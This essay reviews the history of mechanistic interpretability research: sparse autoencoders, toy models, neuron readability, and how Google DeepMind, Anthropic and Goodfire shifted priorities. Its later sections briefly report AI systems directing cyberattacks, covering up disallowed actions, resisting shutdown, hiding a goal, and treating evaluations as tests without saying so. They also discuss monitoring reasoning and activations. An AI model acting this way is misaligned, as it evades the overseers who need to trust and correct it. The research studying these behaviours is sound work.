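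For SAEs, they cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each feature and used the description to pick out the words that activated it. The features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

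The two sets of features differed, though. In the random networks, most features in every layer responded to only one token or a handful. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the scoring method than against SAEs. In a similar check in 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, inspected the resulting features by hand, and found single-token features along with others that made no sense to them.

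The warning also applies to probes, the method that beat SAEs at Google DeepMind. Méloux and colleagues fitted a probe to a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights and found that it could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. This is a problem for anyone who takes a probe as evidence of what a network has learned, but it matters less if the goal is to catch harmful requests, because a detector can be useful even if we don't know why it works.

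Artificial data was useful again here, but late. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) pointed out that earlier tests had typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models have dozens of times as many. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and set the SAEs to match both the total and the average. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

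An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding the features behind them. Conjecture's researchers had worried about this in 2022, before their easier test reassured them. The 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet is not strong evidence that those SAEs found the model's real features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour. The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because in one version the features could still learn a good deal. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves room for a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction.

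Checking SAEs against known answers did not reveal their faults early, as defenders of toy models say it should. The 2022 test was too easy, and practical tests on language models exposed the weakness a year before a harder artificial test explained part of it. The harder test did not depend on any later discovery, and Conjecture's researchers already expected real models to have more features per dimension than their data did. Toy models can provide the early check their defenders describe only if someone makes the toy problem about as difficult as the real one, and researchers who are pleased with a new method have little incentive to do that.

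### What SAEs are good for

Smith and colleagues continued to see some use for SAEs. While preparing their harmful-request data, they used SAE features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also catch such problems, but Smith's team still recommended SAEs for investigating unexplained failures.

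Kantamneni and colleagues also list successes by other researchers, who used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, to find undesirable features in a model trained to predict human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when few labelled examples were available. They note that each study examined a single case and that some compared SAEs with simpler methods more carefully than others did.

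In most of these uses, the researchers lacked labelled examples or did not know in advance what to look for. A linear probe requires examples of the thing it detects, but an SAE doesn't, so researchers can use one to find possibilities that nobody had thought to label. This falls short of a complete list of a model's concepts, but it is useful in an audit. Google DeepMind also still uses the method, despite having lowered its priority. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring the insides of models, offers Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders that the company made for its Gemma 3 models.

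### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs are necessary only if neurons are hard to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are mostly readable. This was a change for Goodfire, whose *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* had earlier called SAEs the most successful tool of their kind.

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any neuron in the last layer made sense. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says he and other researchers misread this evidence. He had helped find the circuit that first seemed to show superposition, in which a car feature appeared to be spread across a set of dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network recovers the car from those neurons, so the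 network was not storing it there.

Cammarata blames the messy last layer on InceptionV1's design. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller networks used broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things in the same neuron.

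He reports similar findings for language models. In Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. Some apparently unrelated jobs developed from one another. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

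If Cammarata is right, researchers were looking under a streetlight, but the result was the opposite of the one critics describe. InceptionV1 was a convenient and widely studied network, though not a toy model, and an oddity of its design made networks in general look harder to understand than they are. That pessimism then helped justify years of work on SAEs.

This view has some independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features, partly because researchers measured an MLP's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before they were mixed made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's influence as well, about 200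 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found doing addition in the same family of models also had simple individual roles.

These results show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but they don't show that most neurons have one meaning. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and his audits of language models preliminary. His 90% is also hard to compare with the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave to neurons in 2023. They sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons seem to have one meaning only when strongly active. Cammarata acknowledges that his figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. The models also differ enormously in size. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer network with 512 neurons, which has far less room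 to give each concept its own neuron. Auditing an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B with Cammarata's method would show how much of the 90% comes from training.

The 2022 toy result would still hold even if Cammarata is right about everything else. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition appears under some conditions and not others, and that a single network can have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Whether real networks meet those conditions is a separate question. A polysemantic neuron is also not proof of superposition, as the toy calculation with four features shows and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues.

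In November 2026, testingthewaters (2026) replied with *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which praised Goodfire's work but asked what text the company had used. An explanation of a neuron is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, but a network may look very readable on familiar text. The reply suggests testing the explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than they would learn by reading the prompt.

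The reply contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's neurons become less readable on such text. But the Google DeepMind result is a good reason to check. In that work, combinations of SAE features worked well on prompts like those in the training data and noticeably worse on new jailbreaks, which are the cases that matter for safety.

### Where the researchers went

Toy models are also supposed to produce skilled researchers, and one way to look for evidence of this is to check who worked on the later papers. *Toy Models of Superposition* has 16 authors. Six of them also worked on the study of the one-layer language model, and three worked on the Claude 3 Sonnet study. Of the 24 authors of the one-layer study, 12 worked on the Claude study. Some of this overlap only shows that colleagues at one company kept working together, but it does mean that the same people took the method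 from small models to a large one.

The five people who wrote the modular addition study are a better test, because it was an algorithmic case study. Tom Lieberum went on to lead the work on multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, and he and Nanda co-wrote Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2026 study of neurons in Llama. Lawrence Chan worked with Nanda on the follow-up study of networks that combine rearrangements, another toy task. At least three of the five therefore went on to study full-sized language models. There was also little sign that solving a neat problem had made them expect neat answers, since Nanda and Lieberum helped report that SAEs, a popular method, had failed.

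Training programmes provide a little more evidence. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels did their critical study of SAEs in Nanda's part of MATS, where newcomers to AI safety work with experienced researchers. Kantamneni was also the first author of the study that looked for the toy network's clock algorithm in language models. By 2026, Neuronpedia listed him among the researchers behind natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text. His career shows ideas from toy models leading to work on current ones, though he got those ideas from reading a toy study and not necessarily from solving toy problems himself. Bau Lab's monthly puzzles are closer to the practice Nanda recommended, but they don't show what the people who solve them do later.

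All of this evidence comes from people who stayed in the field and published, and many of them were strong researchers before they worked on toy models. It shows that people with an early interest in toy networks can go on to do useful work on large ones. To show that toy exercises are better training than the alternatives, someone would have to compare similar beginners who started on small networks with others who started on language models. Researchers can also draw the wrong lesson from a well-studied network. Cammarata spent years on InceptionV1 and says it convinced him of something about neural networks that he no longer believes.

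## Was safety effort misdirected, and how did priorities move?

Researchers who moved from toy models to language models might have done more good by starting with language models, or with something else. To show that toy-model work misdirected safety effort, critics must show that it took up a sizeable share of that effort, that a better use of the effort existed at the time, and that the researchers would have switched to it. For example, a project that needed the models of 2025 was not an option for someone choosing a problem in 2022.

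### How much effort went into toys?

In July 2025, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. His rough estimate covers the whole field and does not separate people who trained toy networks from people who studied language models.

Algorithmic case studies seem to have taken little work. Five people wrote the modular addition paper, and Nanda needed about three weeks to find the algorithm and refine his account of it. The study that made SAEs popular had 24 authors, and Nanda says his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on the method. Author counts are a crude measure of effort, since one author may contribute a few days and another a year. But if interpretability researchers put too much effort into anything, it was more likely SAEs than modular addition.

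Toy results may also have misdirected effort by attracting people to the field, an effect that counting papers would not reveal. After explaining the modular addition result in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda called interpretability "a really fun nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that clever people drop what they were doing. Daniel Tan describes this pull in *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He thinks researchers tend to drift into increasingly esoteric work that makes sense within the field but has little to do with important problems outside it. His example, however, is SAE research outside the big companies rather than toy-model work. He expected hardly anyone else to care about that research.

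### Was there something better to do?

The pragmatists' favourite example of useful work is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it stopped treating scenarios as tests. Nanda said in December 2025 that such work had become possible only very recently, and that researchers could not have studied this behaviour in the same way a year earlier. Researchers who studied modular addition in 2022 therefore could not have chosen this work instead.

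Other options did exist, such as linear probes, which are much older than mechanistic interpretability. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them. They take so little compute that they can run every time someone uses a model. But the task they did so well at, spotting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, requires chat models that refuse some requests and users who have learned to trick them. Neither was common before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

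Researchers could also have studied capable systems that were not language models. Nanda's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program. A team led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim found chess problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not. They worked out a strategic idea the program was using and built a course to teach it to the grandmasters, some of them former world champions, who felt they had learned something new. Nanda knew of no other case in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from an AI system, and he said the work had been "a big pain". The study is a good counterexample to the idea that only toy models were tractable, although its value for safety is less clear.

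A third possibility was to study a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Tan admired Owain Evans's work on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements that A is B often fails to work out that B is A. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 essay, gives a related example from image generation. DALL-E 2 could not spell words, but two months later another system, Imagen, could, so nobody investigated what had gone wrong inside DALL-E 2. This is a fair point about missing abilities, which developers are eager to fix, but a more capable model may be better at deception.

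There were probably better uses for some of the effort, particularly from 2023 onwards, but it is less certain that the same people would have taken them up. After six months of interpretability research, Tan decided his biggest problem was motivation, because he did not enjoy working on basic methods. People who do enjoy that work might have been just as unhappy studying behaviour, and some might have left AI safety altogether. Others were willing to change direction once persuaded. Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, who had both reverse-engineered toy networks, were among the eight people who signed Google DeepMind's pragmatic essay.

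### What researchers expected

Critics also say that toy successes made people too confident. Nanda, who produced the most famous of them, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had once heard that neural networks were inscrutable and found this "extremely depressing". Then he saw Chris Olah's work on image networks, which included neurons that detected curves, and later he found the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition himself. These results made him think researchers might "just understand everything important" happening inside models.

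Nanda's own account supports the critics, because he says that solving a toy network raised his hopes for real ones. But he also remembers thinking that the attempt had a good chance of failing and was worthwhile because success would matter so much.

People often remember their old views as more sensible than they were, so Nanda's earlier remarks are a useful check. In a talk on *concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, he gave the field's core hypothesis as "Models learn human comprehensible algorithms", without saying how many of a model's algorithms this might cover. He was more careful in his other talks and interviews. He concluded from modular addition that understanding was possible "at least in some contexts", which fits the doubts about larger models he expressed to AXRP in 2023. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he called real models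 "messy and ugly and cursed" and said people often made the mistake of ignoring them. Taken together, these remarks are consistent with his later description of a long shot.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which set out much of the programme, was also cautious. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, it compares interpretability to reverse engineering and says that this, if possible, "could potentially" help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models that did not yet exist.

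The clearest case of overconfidence came later, and SAEs caused it. When Tan heard about sparse feature circuits, which trace a model's behaviour through SAE features, he became "incredibly convinced" that such approaches would finally let researchers understand language models from end to end. Toy models may be partly to blame, since an easy test on artificial data had helped launch SAEs, but the results that excited Tan came from language models.

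At least one leading researcher, Cammarata, now thinks the outlook for interpretability is far better than he had feared. A project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

All of this comes from a few prominent researchers, and students and funders may have believed something quite different. These researchers responded to the toy results more with hope than with firm forecasts.

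### Tan leaves for prosaic work

Priorities began to change visibly at the end of 2024, when Tan announced that he was leaving for what he called "prosaic interpretability", which starts from observations of how models behave, without relying on an existing theory of what is inside them. Some readers objected that this was hardly interpretability, and Tan partly agreed.

He thought it "pretty damning" that the indirect-object circuit was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. He argued that if the field had been working well, researchers would already have mapped many interesting circuits in models with seven billion weights. Instead, he said, they could not even agree on what a feature was. His own projects had also gone badly. In Nanda's MATS programme, he worked on extending sparse feature circuits and began to suspect that existing SAEs were not good enough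 to reveal much about circuits. He then looked for the circuit that makes Gemma-2b, a small Google model, refuse requests, and found little of interest.

He also worried that, as companies increasingly sold systems that combined a model with tools and other software, a researcher who studied only the transformer would miss more and more of what mattered. Tan compared mechanistic interpretability to curing diseases by understanding every gene, which is powerful when it works, but doctors practised inoculation long before anyone had a germ theory.

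A commenter reached a similar position for a different reason. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability would clearly be the best approach if advanced AI were a long way off, but he expected advanced AI to arrive too soon. Tan agreed that timing was the crux. Another researcher, Logan Riggs, had argued to him that more capable AI would speed up ambitious interpretability enough for it to be ready in time, but Tan was not convinced.

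Tan was leaving while others were becoming more optimistic. Start-ups such as Goodfire were trying to turn the research into products, and Tan noted that some longtime critics were withdrawing their doubts. The split widened the following spring. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAEs lower priority, and that a month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

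Amodei wanted such a tool for several reasons. Some laws require a company to explain its decisions, scientists may want to know what an AI system has learned about proteins, and people may one day need to judge whether an AI system is sentient. Five years from the essay is 2030, so his forecast could still come true. An MRI scan falls far short of a complete account of the body, so he may also have had something less than full reverse-engineering in mind.

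### Nanda and Google DeepMind

By July 2025, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, Nanda had given up hope of fully understanding a model. He said the idea "hasn't really panned out" because models are too complex and messy. He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model was not deceiving people, since enough would always be left unexplained to conceal deception. He did not expect any other method to guarantee this either.

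He summed up the change as going from a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a medium one. Wiblin's summary of the interview suggests that a medium success might mean picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps. That would miss roughly one concept in five, which might be acceptable for one of several layers of defence but not for a proof of safety.

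Nanda was encouraged by practical results. In the study where teams tried to discover a model's hidden goal, a team with access to an SAE won, though a second team formed by their colleagues did less well. He was disappointed only with one ambition for the field, and he did not want anyone to conclude that the field should shrink.

In December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had made the same change over the past year, mainly because more capable models had made it possible to study new questions by experiment and because it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that had become important, such as long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments. The team allowed that full reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time and investment. It said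 its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed more useful.

### Anthropic's turn

Anthropic's team had also been moving towards practical work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a way to translate activations into ordinary language. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation vector, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt vector match the original, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly.

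The layout resembles an SAE's, with sentences in place of a list of features. It also has a familiar weakness, which is that nothing in the training directly rewards true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared the descriptions with the results of other methods and tested the tool on a practical problem. AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

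On 3 December 2026, the team made the new direction official. Its main goal had long been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team would also study models at several levels of abstraction.

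Several of Lindsey's reasons concern how models now behave. Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone has to investigate such incidents, and that often requires knowing what was going on inside the model when it acted.

Another reason is that people may soon learn less by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its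 monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### The groups that kept going

Work on ambitious interpretability continued despite these announcements. Gao published his defence of it in the same month as Google DeepMind's essay, and ARC kept looking for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. Even Anthropic, while its priorities were shifting that year, published a study with the stated hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program".

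*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study connections that are only a side effect of superposition. Such a connection may link two unrelated features, so anyone reading the weights would see a relationship that plays no useful part in the model. If researchers could identify these connections, they could remove them and study the simpler network that was left.

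Turner and colleagues had already examined the problem in a toy model. They had also seen signs of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. The one-layer model was an intermediate case, trained on real data but small enough to examine closely. Nanda used to recommend this kind of toy research, which starts from a puzzle in a large model. The work also suggests that the change at Anthropic was one of emphasis.

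Goodfire was more optimistic. Cammarata claimed that researchers could now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and he wanted them to run experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents doing much of the work. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9%, which suggests relatively few neurons matter at any one moment.

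Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of attention. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Potts thought it was little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is hard to compare with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of ARC's standard for understanding a model. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

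The dispute between ambitious and pragmatic researchers has become less sharp in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, agree with Cammarata that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, but they judge neurons by how useful they are for safety work. Without any labelled examples, they picked out neurons that generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models. A pragmatist could accept all of this as progress without taking a position on whether networks are "already clean".

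### Which causes mattered?

Disappointment with SAEs is the best-documented cause of the earlier changes. It was central to Tan's decision, and he said SAEs that produced readable circuits would still be "a big win". At Google DeepMind it was one of several reasons. If SAEs had beaten simpler methods there, the team might have kept prioritising them, but it would still have had new and more worrying behaviour to study.

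More capable models influenced priorities at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The same progress could also help ambitious work, and Cammarata and Riggs hoped it would provide the labour to complete it. But more capable models made waiting harder to justify. When a deployed model has attacked a real system, a method that can help to explain the attack now is more attractive than one that might be ready in ten years.

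Less readable reasoning is a separate cause, and it makes interpretability more important in general. Google DeepMind could investigate Gemini's resistance to shutdown largely by reading what the model wrote, but if models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will have to examine their internals more often. Combined with a deadline of 6 to 18 months, this favours partial understanding over full understanding, though it would not do so on its own.

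The streetlight critique deserves some credit for the change in priorities at Google DeepMind. In its essay, the team thanks nine people, including Casper and Potts, for making the essay's points earlier and influencing its thinking, but it does not specify which of Casper's points it means. The team's insistence on useful tasks and on comparisons with simpler methods is close to his engineering standard, and its reluctance to explore toy models resembles his complaint about toy tasks. But the team attributes the timing of the change to its own disappointing results and the arrival of better models.

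The case for crediting the critique with the other changes is weaker. Tan's worry about esoteric research resembles Wentworth's, but he presents it as a lesson from his own experience. Lindsey's reasons concern the behaviour of current models and the tools for monitoring them, and they would apply even if nobody had ever studied toy models.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

In his reply to Google DeepMind's essay, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing direction openly, since "most people pivot quietly", and then argued that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He had been sceptical for years, which he said was why he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. He thought the community should ask why the approach had been so dominant, and suggested that "genius worship", particularly of Olah, was part of the reason.

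Hendrycks took his position before most of the results came in, so it was not just hindsight. But the failure of a long shot does not by itself show that it was a bad bet. As an invented example, suppose a sceptic gave full reverse-engineering a 1% chance of success by 2025, optimists gave it a higher chance, and an observer thought the two sides equally likely to be right. The table shows how far the failure should move the observer towards the sceptic.

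| Chance of success according to the optimists | Probability that the sceptic was right, after the failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 91% |

If the optimists had put the chance of success at 20%, they too expected to fail, so the failure is only weak evidence for the sceptic's view over theirs. Nanda's recollections put him near the top of the table, while Tan in his most enthusiastic period was nearer the bottom. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against Tan's former confidence than against Nanda's more modest hopes. Hendrycks also argued that large models are too complex for short explanations, and that argument has to be judged on its merits. If Cammarata is right about neurons, it is too early to say what the outcome was.

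Nanda still thinks it was right to test how far the ambitious approach could go. He told The Inside View that it was embarrassing how little people had tried, and that it would be far worse if AI killed everyone when researchers could have looked inside it but hadn't made the effort. This is a good reason to try, but it is no guide to how much effort to spend or when to stop.

The case for misdirection is strongest when it comes to how long Nanda's team worked on improving SAEs before comparing them with simpler methods. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, while the team was improving its scores for how well SAEs rebuilt a model's activations. The team learned much more once it asked what SAEs could do that simpler methods could not. It could have asked this sooner, since linear probes already existed and Casper had been calling since 2023 for tools that could compete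 with the ones engineers used.
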